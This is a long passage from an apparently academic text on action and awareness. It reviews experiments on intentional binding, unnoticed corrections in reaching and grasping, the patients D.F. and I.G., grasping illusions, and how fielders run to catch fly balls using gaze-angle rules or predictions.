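The two approaches are easier to reconcile if they explain different things. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues distinguish a feeling of agency, which accompanies a movement without reflection, from a judgement of agency, which people make when they ask themselves who did it. *The active self in autism* (2026) uses this distinction to make sense of conflicting studies. One found that autistic people were as good as others at judging whether they controlled what they saw. Another, which measured their eye movements, suggested that they were less aware of controlling their gaze. The studies may have measured different aspects of agency.

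A comparator could contribute mainly to the feeling, while the judgement also draws on what the person was thinking, who else was present and what usually happens. The brain might weigh these cues by how reliable they are. Someone typing on her own keyboard can rely on well-practised predictions. Someone trying an unfamiliar video game, with two other people holding controllers, has to work out from the screen which character she is moving. This kind of account can fit both the patients and Wegner's illusions, but it can also fit almost any other result unless researchers say in advance how much each cue should count.

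### Measuring agency by the clock

Asking people whether they caused something mostly reveals their judgements, so Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) looked for a less direct measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine people watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key when they chose to. In some blocks of trials, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and they reported the time of either the press or the tone. In other blocks, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the hand twitch before the tone, or a pulse elsewhere on the head produced only a click. The researchers compared each reported time with the times people gave when the same event happened alone.

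| What came before the tone | Shift in the time of that event | Shift in the time of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

On these figures, the 250-millisecond interval would seem to last 189 milliseconds after a voluntary press and 308 after a twitch. Haggard and colleagues called the apparent shortening "intentional binding". In a second experiment, with twelve people, the binding was strongest when the tone came quickly and after a predictable delay. The tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when the delay was fixed at 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early when it was fixed at 650.

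Later work by Haggard and James Moore suggests that binding depends on both prediction and inference. Pacherie reports that when a press was likely to produce a tone, people perceived the press as later than it was even on trials without a tone, so they must have been relying on a prediction. When tones were less likely, people perceived the press as later only if a tone followed. This is some evidence that people combine cues and give more weight to a prediction when it is reliable.

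Many researchers went on to use binding as a measure of the sense of agency, but something similar can happen without an action of one's own. Andreas Wohlschläger and colleagues found the effect when people watched somebody else press the key, though not when a machine pressed it. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (2024), later experiments found binding wherever people took one event to cause another, even when the experimenters controlled for agency and intention. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) also notes that the effect disappeared when people came to believe that the first event hadn't caused the second. If so, a voluntary key press may produce strong binding because it is an especially clear example of a cause.

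People usually report a stronger sense of agency as they get better at a task, but *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding, which is meant to measure that sense, weakened as participants learned. Kong (2026) argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that most research measures control over outside effects, with less on control over bodily movements and very little on control over decisions. For example, a person might feel less responsible for an outside effect, such as a tone that follows her key press, while having no doubt that she moved her finger.

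Studies of patients are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Triggiani and colleagues describe one in which eight people with schizophrenia showed stronger binding than eight people without it. Triggiani and colleagues suggest that the patients may have trouble telling apart events that happen close together, so they would report a shorter interval whether or not they felt they had caused the tone. This would be a simpler explanation than an exaggerated sense of agency, which would be odd in a disorder that leads some people to disown their actions.

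## Reaching and grasping: corrections people make without noticing

The woman in the invented example corrected her reach without noticing when her sleeve caught on the table. Since the 1970s, researchers have produced similar errors in the laboratory, either by moving the object a person is reaching for or by giving them a false view of their own hand. They can then compare how the hand moved with what the person says happened.

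### A target that moves during an eye movement

People who reach for something off to one side usually look at it first. Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013) report in *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* that the eyes typically jump towards a target about 200 milliseconds after it appears, and the hand starts moving 50 to 100 milliseconds later. People see very little during this eye movement, called a saccade, so an experimenter can move the target at that moment without their seeing it move. When Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues did this in 1979, their participants couldn't report a small displacement but could still point to the target's new position.

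In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc used the same trick to study how people correct a reach that is already under way. Participants pointed at a target, with the hand hidden from view as soon as it moved. On some trials, mixed at random with ordinary ones, the target jumped slightly nearer or further away during the saccade. As Gaveau and colleagues report, nobody noticed a jump, yet the point where the finger landed shifted by the same distance as the target. These reaches took about as long as ordinary ones, and the hand sped up and slowed down in a single smooth curve. When people correct a reach deliberately, they tend to add a second small movement, which takes extra time.

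People probably missed the jump because they couldn't tell whether the target had moved or their eyes had fallen short of it. A first saccade typically falls about 10% short of its target, and people don't detect an error of 10 to 20% when their eyes land. For a target 20 degrees to the side, that would be 2 to 4 degrees.

The participants in 1986 didn't learn of the jump from their own pointing corrections either. This might seem surprising because, as Chua and Enns (2005) note, people are hardly aware of their eye movements but are fully conscious of moving their hands and can feel where a hand has gone.

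Once their eyes had landed, the participants could see the target in its new position, but they were unaware that it had moved and that they had changed course to reach it. So a person can correct an error without being aware of the error, but the experiment doesn't show that the correction relied on anything she couldn't see.

### The hand before the report

People who notice a change may do so too late to have used it. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) measured this delay in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*. Participants reached to grasp an object that sometimes shifted just as their hand began to move. They had to correct the movement, and to say "Tah!" as soon as they became aware of the shift.

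The first sign of a correction was that the hand's acceleration peaked early, at 107 milliseconds instead of the usual 120. The "Tah!" came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began. The researchers checked whether the two tasks interfered with each other, and found that people corrected their reach and spoke just as quickly when they did only one of the tasks.

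These checks don't show how long it takes to say a syllable after becoming aware of something. Castiello and his colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the "Tah!" signals awareness. Even if speaking took 200 milliseconds, the participants would have become aware of the shift after about 220 milliseconds, still well after the hand had begun to adjust. The gap may therefore be much shorter than 300 milliseconds, but the delay before speaking would have to be implausibly long to close it.

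### A crooked movement that looks straight

Other experiments have left the target alone and changed what people see of their own movement. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had thirteen people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer turned the line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so people had to move their hand the other way to make the line look straight. For a 20-centimetre line, a 10-degree correction would take the hand about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

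The participants made these corrections consistently, but when they had to say after each trial which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed. Four tended to choose the correct side and the other nine the wrong one. In a second session they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed and did little better, so their errors didn't come only from difficulty putting the direction into words.

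People do notice larger rotations. In a tracking task described in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, they noticed a rotation of 60 degrees but couldn't tell one of 20 degrees from no rotation at all, even though it changed their paths and increased their errors. Only the 60-degree rotation continued to affect their movements after the experimenters removed it partway along the path.

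Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people are not aware of the signals that their own movements generate. A more modest explanation is that people sense limb position imprecisely. In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, Evans, Taylor and Landy (2025) had twenty students reach without seeing their hands and then turn a dial to show where the hand had gone. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the sense of hand position is typically off by about 7 degrees. Someone relying on that sense would often miss a deviation of 5 degrees and could easily doubt one of 10, especially while seeing a straight line.

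The visible line must have been persuasive, since it gave the participants false evidence about what they had to judge. They still knew that they were drawing a line straight ahead, and they could see that they were succeeding. But they didn't know that they were moving their hands to the left, so in Anscombe's terms they weren't doing that intentionally, even though they were steering their hands there.

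### A correction people cannot withhold

Participants would have wanted to make all the corrections described so far. In 2000, Laure Pisella and others tested what happens when people have decided not to correct their movements.

Participants pointed quickly at a green dot on a screen. On a fifth of the trials, the dot jumped sideways as the finger started moving. Six people had to follow the dot if it jumped, and another six had to stop moving at once. Each person made 800 pointing movements under various time limits. The group that had to stop nevertheless touched the dot in its new position on 9% of the trials in which it jumped. They knew they had made a mistake and were often annoyed about it.

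Ordinary carelessness probably doesn't explain the nine per cent, because the unwanted corrections were concentrated in movements lasting between about 200 and 300 milliseconds. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, people who were trying to stop corrected as often as people who were trying to follow. When movements lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, people had time to stop.

Even more telling, the finger landed on the dot's new position. If these people had merely failed to stop a fast movement in time, they would have touched the place where the dot had been. Something had steered the hand to the new position while they were trying to stop it.

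The experiment therefore separates guided from voluntary movement. The change of course was guided, since it compensated for the target's jump and took the hand to it. It wasn't voluntary, because for a fraction of a second the person could neither withhold it nor stop it. The reach as a whole was still voluntary, since she had agreed to point at the dot and could have kept her hand in her lap. So a single movement may be voluntary as a reach for the dot but not as a swerve to the right.

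Whether the person guided the swerve, or only some part of her did, is less clear. Frankfurt asked the same question about the pupil. The swerve served her own aim of touching the dot, and without that aim there would have been no reach to correct. But she had also decided to give up the aim if the dot jumped. On Buehler's account, the swerve probably wasn't hers, because it happened before executive control could take effect. Someone who thinks guidance belongs to the whole reach could say that she was still guiding it, but with an aim that was a quarter of a second out of date. The second description seems more natural, because she launched the movement herself and it did what she had launched it to do.

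These corrections occur even when they have no lasting use. *Contextual cues are not unique for motor learning* describes an experiment in which a target jumped two centimetres to the side and back a quarter of a second later. People holding a robotic handle pushed sideways after it within about 200 milliseconds, and how hard they pushed depended on how far their hand had travelled when the target moved.

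The automatic system seems to respond only to certain kinds of information. In another of Pisella's conditions, a red dot and a green dot swapped colours, so the green target changed places although neither dot moved. People who had to stop when this happened made no unwanted corrections, while those who had to follow the green dot could do so, but their movements took longer.

A stroke had damaged the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain in a patient known as I.G. She could see the dot jump, say which way it had gone, and stop her hand as fast as anyone else. But she made none of the unwanted corrections that healthy participants made, and when she meant to follow the dot she usually did so slowly. Healthy participants said that redirecting a movement took less concentration than interrupting it, whereas I.G. found stopping easier because she had to work out where the dot had gone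 before she could change direction. She had optic ataxia, which makes reaching inaccurate, and Andersen, Andersen and colleagues (2014) likewise list an inability to correct a reach under way among its features.

### What a report leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence compares a movement with a report, and people can fail to report something they were aware of because they have forgotten it or felt too unsure to mention it. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference and the multisensory integration*, for example, the direction of a cursor differed from the direction of the hand by up to 17.5 degrees, by a different amount on each trial. In an interview afterwards, none of the participants said that they had noticed. But the experimenters had told them that the study was about attention and remembered sensations, so they might well have forgotten a brief doubt about the cursor on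 one trial, or thought it irrelevant. Asking after every movement, as Fourneret and Jeannerod did, is better because it is more likely to detect such doubts.

As another precaution, Bridgeman and Lawrence Stark removed the option of saying "I didn't notice". They made people choose between two alternatives when a target had shifted during a saccade, so that even a faint impression could help them. People's answers still contained no information about the shift, although the shift affected where they pointed. This is good evidence that the original participants weren't just being cautious, though some later experimenters did not find the same gap between pointing and judging.

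More recently, researchers have asked people how confident they are in their movements. This confidence can mean at least two things. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* gives the example of a person who misses a target by a wide margin. She may be quite sure where her hand is and therefore have little confidence that she hit the target.

Evans and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence while twenty students unknowingly changed how they reached. The students reached for a target 15 centimetres ahead and saw a cursor instead of their hand. A computer controlled the cursor's direction, which swung up to 10 degrees to either side and back over every twenty trials. The students knew the cursor was misleading and had been told to ignore it. Even so, every student's reaches drifted away from it, first to one side and then to the other.

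In one session, the students showed where they thought their hand had gone, then set the width of an arc around that point. They earned the most points for a narrow arc that contained the true direction. In sixteen of the twenty students, the reported direction swung back and forth in time with the cursor. In about half the group, it shifted roughly the same way as the hand, so these students had picked up something about a drift they hadn't intended. In three students, it shifted with the cursor instead, away from the hand.

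The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. In each session, confidence rose and fell with the drift in eleven students but not in the other nine. When students judged the position of their hands, those eleven earned about 208 points on average, compared with 401 for the others. Their confidence evidently responded to the conflict between cursor and hand, but this made their ratings less useful. A change in confidence may therefore show that a person has registered something without showing that she knows what it is.

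People can also be less able to detect a change but still able to judge their own performance. *Going 'meta'*, a 2025 review, describes a small study of patients with functional neurological disorder, whose movements are disturbed without nervous system damage that would explain it. The patients used a joystick to draw a straight line that the computer sometimes deflected. They corrected less than healthy people and needed a larger deflection to notice it, but they were still appropriately more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

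This ability may be partly the same for different kinds of movement. According to *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, if people's confidence tracked their accuracy well in a purely motor task, it also tended to track it well when they could see the results of the movement (a correlation of 0.57 in thirty people). Oancea (2024), in *Measuring Conscious Monitoring and Metacognition of Motor Performance*, asks separately about the start, middle and end of a reach to find out when people have this knowledge.

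People seem to register more than they report, and the gap is largest when they simply answer "no" after the experiment. But they may not experience everything they register. If a student's dial setting follows a drift in her hand, she may have felt it, or she may have chosen a direction that seemed right without knowing why. Better measures can miss fewer experiences, but they can't settle which of these happened, because any measure sensitive enough to detect the faintest experience may also detect information that the person doesn't experience at all.

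### The woman who could post a card

The results on healthy people leave open whether vision can guide a hand using features the person doesn't consciously see. The best-known evidence that it can comes from D.F., a patient who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied her for many years, and *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* (Kelly, 2002) quotes their description at length to support a philosophical account of skilled movement. D.F. could barely tell simple shapes apart by looking. Yet within weeks she could reach for and grasp everyday objects accurately, and she could walk round obstacles and catch a ball or a short stick.

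Milner and Goodale tested her with an upright disc that had a slot cut in it. They set the slot at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees and asked her to report its angle, either in words or by turning a second slot to match. Her answers bore little relation to the real angle. But when they asked her to put her hand, or a card, through the slot from an arm's length away, she had no particular difficulty. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she wasn't feeling for the edge of the slot and adjusting at the last moment.

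Milner and Goodale explained this by proposing that visual information takes two pathways through the brain. The lower pathway, the ventral stream, runs from the back of the head to the temporal lobe, and they hold that it supports recognition and conscious seeing. The upper pathway, the dorsal stream, runs to the parietal lobe and guides movements as they happen. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the ventral stream. I.G. had damage in the dorsal stream, and she could see the jumps that her hand didn't automatically follow. The two patients together make a better case than either alone. If reporting were simply harder than acting, damage might always impair reporting first, but I.G. could report what she couldn't quickly act on.

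Critics have raised several doubts about D.F. In 2012, Thomas Schenk argued that she was relying on touch. She feels a block's width when she picks it up and could use this to correct her next attempt, but she gets no such help when she only judges the width. Schenk had her look at a block in a mirror while she reached for a second block behind the mirror, placed where the reflection appeared to be. When there was no second block to touch, she no longer opened her hand to suit the size of the block she saw.

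Milner and Goodale's side replied that closing one's hand on nothing is miming, not grasping. Earlier experiments, which Kelly also describes, had already found that healthy people shape their grip differently when they mime grasping an object from memory. Robert Whitwell and colleagues then had D.F. reach for objects whose visible width varied from trial to trial, while the object she actually touched was always the same width. She couldn't use touch to judge the width of what she saw, but she still opened her hand wider for the wider ones. This answers Schenk's version of the objection fairly well, though it leaves Milner and Goodale's side with the slightly awkward result that D.F.'s visual guidance works only if there is something solid where she reaches.

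Another objection is that D.F. can still see quite a lot, including colours and textures, and may have picked up the angle from some remaining clue. But the same clue would have been available when she had to report the angle, so anyone raising this objection would need to explain why she could use it only when posting a card.

The extent of her damage is a more serious problem. Carbon monoxide starves the whole brain of oxygen, and later scans found damage in her parietal lobes too. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues also compared her with a larger group of healthy people and concluded that her movements were less normal than earlier studies had suggested. These findings make it risky to treat her as a person with one pathway missing and the other intact, and a great deal of theory has rested on this one case. But damage to the dorsal stream can't explain why she acts better than she reports,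 since it should make her act worse.

### Does an illusion deceive the hand?

If conscious vision and the guidance of the hand use different pathways, some illusions might affect one and not the other. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported testing this illusion with thin discs that people could pick up. As people reach for a disc, they open their thumb and finger a little wider than the disc, and wider for larger discs. In the experiment, the opening depended much more on a disc's real size than on how large it looked. Many textbooks took this as a demonstration that healthy people have the same separation seen in D.F.

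Volker Franz objected that the comparison was unfair because people judged two discs against each other, one that looked too large and one that looked too small, but grasped only one. If small circles made a disc look one millimetre larger and large circles made it look one millimetre smaller, the illusion would measure two millimetres in the judgement and one in the grasp, even if both used the same visual information. When Franz and colleagues matched the two tasks in 2000 by having people judge and grasp a single disc, the illusion affected both to a similar degree.

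Goodale's group suggested that people were treating the surrounding circles as obstacles and opening their fingers to suit the gaps, which would only look like an effect of the illusion. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016 in four laboratories with 144 participants, far more than earlier studies had used. They repeated the conditions behind the obstacle explanation and added some of their own. They found that the illusion did affect grasping and that obstacle avoidance couldn't account for the effect. Whitwell and Goodale defended the older two-disc display, but after Franz's objection it is hard to see how that display alone could show that the illusion doesn't affect grasping.

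So the Ebbinghaus illusion no longer provides good evidence for the two pathways, but it doesn't refute them either. The illusion might arise before the pathways divide and so affect both, or the pathways might exchange information. But if the hypothesis allows for these possibilities, it makes no definite prediction about illusions.

### Zombies at the controls

Findings like these have led some philosophers and scientists to say that "zombie systems", which operate outside awareness, largely steer the body. The philosopher Andy Clark made the best-known case for this in 2001. He argued that conscious vision helps people choose a target and the kind of action to perform on it, while other processes work out the movement. This contradicts the ordinary assumption that the fine detail people see guides their fingers. Milner and Goodale compare this division of labor to that between an operator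 who picks out a rock on a screen and a distant robot that works out how to reach it.

For small corrections, the evidence supports Clark's picture well. People adjust to target jumps they don't notice, they begin to adjust before they can report a jump, and they sometimes can't help adjusting. But most of these experiments show that people are unaware of a change or of their own correction, whereas Clark's claim is about whether people experience the visual details that guide the hand. In the saccade experiments, participants could see the target where it ended up, so those results are compatible with conscious vision helping to guide the hand. His claim depends more on D.F. and the illusions, and the illusions have turned out to be weak evidence for it.

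Christopher Mole offered a way to resist even the case of D.F., pointing out that a gesture can express part of what someone experiences. A man who holds his hands apart and says "the fish was this big" may have no figure in centimetres, but he still knows how big it was. Perhaps D.F. experienced the slot as being at *this* angle, where the turn of her hand supplied the meaning of "this". She would then have experienced the angle but been unable to compare or describe it. The reply is ingenious, and a fair warning against concluding that people lack an experience because they can't answer one kind of question about it. But it has trouble with the second slot, because D.F. also failed when she could answer by turning something with her hand, which one might expect to be easy for a person whose experience was available in gestures.

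Robert Briscoe and John Schwenkler argued in 2015 that conscious vision helps to program movements as well as select their targets, especially when an action needs deliberate attention. Threading a needle seems to be an example, since people watch the thread and the eye of the needle and adjust one to the other. The slower corrections in Pisella's experiments fit this view. People could follow a target that had swapped colours, and I.G. could follow one that had jumped, as long as they had time to do it deliberately. These corrections show that the fast automatic system isn't the only one that can redirect a hand, though they don't prove that the conscious experience itself guided the movement.

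Shepherd, in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, agrees that strong versions of the zombie claim are false and that visual experience sometimes contributes to control. He also considers the experience of trying. Someone lifting a heavy weight feels strain in the arm and pressure on the wrist, but she also experiences herself as directing effort towards lifting it. Shepherd argues that the brain activity underlying this experience isn't separate from the activity that directs the effort. If so, the experience of trying can't be merely a report that a separate process produces afterwards.

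He thinks it doesn't matter that people are unaware of small adjustments, because the experience of trying is directed at lifting the weight or moving the arm, while lower-level processes with their own goals handle the details. He also grants that the experience comes and goes. On a long walk, his attention can wander until his legs seem to move by themselves. An experience of trying can't be what keeps him walking then, so his argument gives consciousness a role in only some stretches of an action and doesn't explain the rest.

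Hommel (2017), in *Conscious and Unconscious Control of Spatial Action*, calls people's lack of insight into how they carry out their aims "executive ignorance". Someone who ties her shoes every day can say little more about how she does it than an onlooker could. Hommel adds that there is no evidence of voluntary action without a conscious representation of the goal. The reaching experiments couldn't have provided any, because the participants had all heard the instructions and agreed to follow them. Even D.F., who couldn't report the angle of the slot, knew that she was posting a card.

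## Catching a ball: a skill whose method the catcher cannot report

The corrections in the reaching experiments took a fraction of a second, so people might not notice them just because they are brief. Running to catch a high ball takes three or four seconds, and the catcher usually watches the ball for most of that time. He knows that he is running and why. But he can't say how he knows which way to run, and some catchers describe a method that would make them miss the ball if they followed it.

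Judging early in a ball's flight where it will land is hard. If a machine fires three balls upward at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second, the first will land 5 metres in front of him, the second where he stands, and the third 5 metres behind him. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, point out that the three paths have hardly separated after 840 milliseconds. Yet in 74% of the catches they filmed, the fielder had started running in the right direction by then.

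### The angle of the catcher's gaze

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could get the information he needs from how steeply he has to look up. If *a* is the angle of his gaze above the horizontal, then tan *a* is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him.

Ignore air resistance for now. Suppose the ball leaves at eye height with upward speed *u*, travels horizontally at a steady speed *v*, and returns to eye height after *T* seconds. Its height after *t* seconds is *ut* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Since the height is zero again at time *T*, *u* must equal ½*gT*. For a catcher standing at the landing point:

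1. The ball's height is *y* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*).
2. Its horizontal distance from him is *x* = *v*(*T* − *t*).
3. Dividing the height by the distance gives tan *a* = *gt*/(2*v*).

The remaining time, *T* − *t*, cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate for the whole flight. If *v* is 15 metres per second and *g* is 9.8, the tangent is 0.33 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.98 after three. The angle itself is about 18, 33 and 44 degrees at those times, so it rises by less each second.

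If this flight lasts four seconds, the ball peaks after two, nearly 20 metres up. A second later it has fallen about 5 metres, but the catcher is looking up more steeply because the ball is much closer. His gaze keeps rising until the ball arrives.

The tangent behaves differently if he is standing in the wrong place:

| Time | At the landing point | 10 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
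| 1 second | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2 seconds | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 seconds | 0.98 | 0.59 | 2.94 |

When he is too far back, the tangent grows more and more slowly, then shrinks as the ball drops in front of him. When he is too far forward, it grows faster and faster until the ball passes over his head. Chapman suggested that fielders run so that the tangent grows at a steady rate. For example, if the fielder who is 10 metres too far back runs forward at 2.5 metres per second from launch, the tangent grows by 0.28 every second and he reaches the landing point with the ball. A worked problem from Open Book Publishers proves that the tangent grows steadily for any fielder who runs to the catch at a constant speed.

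This method has two problems for fielders. To choose the right constant speed, the fielder would need to know where and when the ball will land, which is what he is trying to find out. Air resistance also changes the flight considerably. One of the balls that McLeod and Dienes fired travelled 36 metres, but it would have gone about 46 without air.

McLeod and Dienes gave a simpler explanation of why cancelling the acceleration works, which avoids both problems. The definition of the tangent can be rearranged as *x* = *y*/tan *a*. If the fielder keeps the tangent growing steadily, it will still be positive when the ball comes down to eye height. At that moment *y* is zero, so *x* must be zero too, and he and the ball are in the same place. The argument holds whatever the shape of the flight and whether or not he runs at a constant speed, provided he can run fast enough.

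### How fielders actually run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, most of them cricketers, as a bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each. The balls landed unpredictably, up to about 10 metres in front of or behind the fielder. Each man waited about half a second, then ran at a speed that kept the tangent's acceleration close to zero. The speeds followed no common pattern. The fielders accelerated all the way on long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones.

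Unless he had to run only a metre or two, the fielder was still moving when he made the catch. This is odd if he knew where the ball would land, because getting there early and waiting would be safer. To test this, McLeod and Dienes fired some balls at a steeper angle, so that they landed in about the same place but took four seconds instead of three. The fielder used the extra second to run more slowly, and again arrived at the same time as the ball.

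One of the failed catches also fits the rule. A fielder set off too slowly for a ball that was going over his head. The tangent's acceleration stayed above zero, and he kept speeding up until the ball was out of reach. A control loop that works to bring the acceleration to zero would be expected to do the same. But McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the fielders knew where the ball would land. The fielders may have known but not used that knowledge.

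### Straight lines and predictions

When the ball is going to one side rather than straight at the fielder, McLeod, Reed and Dienes note, many different paths would let him cancel the acceleration, and the rule doesn't explain why he takes one of them. Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed in 1995 that he runs so that the ball appears to climb in a straight line. The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) reported that this could explain why fielders run into walls, since they would be following a rule that takes them to the ball without working out where it is heading. A rival proposal keeps Chapman's rule for movement towards and away from the ball, and adds that the fielder keeps the ball at a roughly constant sideways angle.

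Some errors on the field also suggest that players rely on what they see from moment to moment. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) discusses balls hit almost straight up, which can make professional infielders stagger under them. Teams practise these catches a great deal but improve little, which suggests that the players' technique is at fault. According to Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), fielders keep cancelling the acceleration even when such balls follow very unusual paths. The staggering is weaker evidence against prediction, though, because an unusual path would also mislead a player who was predicting an ordinary one.

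The main alternative is that fielders predict where the ball will land. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the claim that great outfielders such as Willie Mays looked at the ball, worked out where it would come down, ran there at full speed and waited. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren compared this account with the two rules in virtual reality, where they could make a ball leave its natural path in mid-flight. They tested eight men and four women, all experienced players, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The players moved as the acceleration rule predicted. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the result went against popular models in which people have the world's physical laws in their heads.

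A more recent experiment points the other way. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that people continually predict the ball's landing point and time of arrival, using gravity and the size of the ball as known quantities. At launch, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The ball's real size divided by the angle it fills in the fielder's view gives its distance.
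2. The distance multiplied by the rate at which his gaze begins to rise gives the ball's upward speed.
3. Twice the upward speed divided by *g* gives the flight time.

A fielder who assumes the wrong value of *g* will get the wrong flight time, and may run differently. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore had people run after a virtual football while gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. They analysed eleven people, who each did 900 trials. The running paths changed with gravity in a way that the acceleration rule couldn't reproduce, even with extra adjustable settings. The predictive model fitted best if people weighted Earth's gravity at about 0.19 and the simulated gravity at 0.81. Under normal gravity, the two models predict almost the same paths, so the result doesn't contradict that of Fink and his colleagues.

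People had unusually good reasons to predict the ball's flight in this task. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and they had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had arrived. It also landed only 3 metres from where they started. *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), an earlier study of hidden flights, likewise reported errors that fitted a prediction based on gravity. People may steer by sight while they can see the ball and depend more on prediction when they can't. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, describes a model meant to explain the various strategies as products of a single control system. How much that system predicts depends on how uncertain its observations are and how long the flight lasts.

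Fielders also seem to know something that the acceleration rule doesn't supply. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that people don't use optical acceleration to judge whether they can reach a ball. The evidence suggests that a fielder can reach a ball without first working out where it will land, but it doesn't show that he has no idea where the ball is going.

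### What catchers say

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to run forward, run back or stay put. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how people use it was wrong.

Some of the others said "experience", but they couldn't say what experience had taught them. The rest said they used the highest point of the flight. If it was halfway between them and the thrower, they were in the right place, and if it was nearer the thrower, they ran forward. This can't be how they do it. Fielders set off before the ball reaches its highest point, and a person watching a ball come straight at him can't see when it gets there, because his gaze is still rising smoothly. Air resistance also makes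 the flight lopsided.

Reed and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people know about their gaze but don't think to mention it. They explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change as the students watched different throws. Most answered correctly for balls that would fall short or go overhead. For a ball they would catch at eye level, accuracy was only 28%, and a third said that their gaze would rise and fall symmetrically. The students were as confident about this throw as about the others, and those who played at a high level did no better.

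In the third experiment, which made the question as easy as possible, nine students caught balls thrown from 8 metres away while paying attention to their gaze. After each throw, they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Reed and colleagues compared each student's choice with a film of the catch made closest to eye level. In all nine catches, the angle of gaze had risen throughout, at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description, six said that the angle had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

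The six may not have been as wrong as they seem. By Chapman's formula, a standing catcher's gaze should still be rising by about 25 degrees per second when a ball thrown from 8 metres away arrives after one second, which is hard to mistake for no movement. But the film recorded the direction from the eye to the ball, not where the eye was pointing. Students who stopped following the ball just before it reached their hands might have been right that their gaze had stopped rising. This doesn't explain why two reported a drop, or why people in the second experiment wrongly described a fall that would have begun much earlier.

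Perhaps people control some other quantity and the experimenters asked about the wrong one. The work on prediction makes this more plausible than it was in 2010. Reed and colleagues reply that any such quantity would be closely related to the angle of gaze, so people who were conscious of it should have been able to work out how the angle changed. They may be expecting too much, since people don't always draw easy inferences from what they know. But no catcher in these experiments described another method that would work.

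People also have false beliefs about the ball. In a study by Hecht and Bertamini (2000), up to half of the participants thought that a thrown ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the hand. Shaffer and McBeath (2005), in *Naive beliefs in baseball*, found that people think a fly ball reaches its highest point much later than it does, however much baseball they have played. Their estimates matched the point where they were looking up most steeply. In the four-second flight above, that would be just before the catch, although the ball is highest after two seconds.

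The students in Reed's experiments wrongly assumed that their gaze must fall because the ball falls, while the people in Shaffer and McBeath's study seem to have assumed that the ball was still rising because their gaze was. The second mistake suggests that information about gaze does influence people's judgements, but that they take it for information about the ball.

### Whose rule is it?

A fielder who is asked why he is running backwards will say that he wants to catch the ball. If we then ask why he is keeping the tangent of his gaze's angle of elevation growing steadily, he will say that he had no idea he was. So by Anscombe's test he is intentionally running to catch the ball, but he isn't intentionally keeping that growth steady, though he does both in the same run. He is aware of his purpose, the ball and his running, but not of how his speed depends on what he sees.

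The fielder still knows a good deal about catching, including that he should watch the ball and run forward if it is falling short. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* challenges the common view that skill is independent of such knowledge. The experiments show only that he can catch without knowing one particular fact, the one a scientist would use to describe his method.

The catcher follows a rule he would deny following, in the sense that his running speed varies with his gaze as the rule describes. He doesn't follow it as a cook follows a recipe. Reed and colleagues suppose that the strengths of connections between neurons embody the rule, without any statement of it in the brain. They describe an artificial network that took the changing angle of gaze as its input and produced running speeds. After about 50 rounds of selection, it used the same strategy as people, though nobody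 had given it the rule.

One might then conclude that only a part of the fielder follows the rule, as only a part of him widens his pupils. His beliefs affect the rule no more than they affect the pupil's reflex. If he believed that his gaze should go up and then down, and ran to make it do that, he would never catch anything. Reed and colleagues suggest it is an advantage that such beliefs cannot influence the successful strategy.

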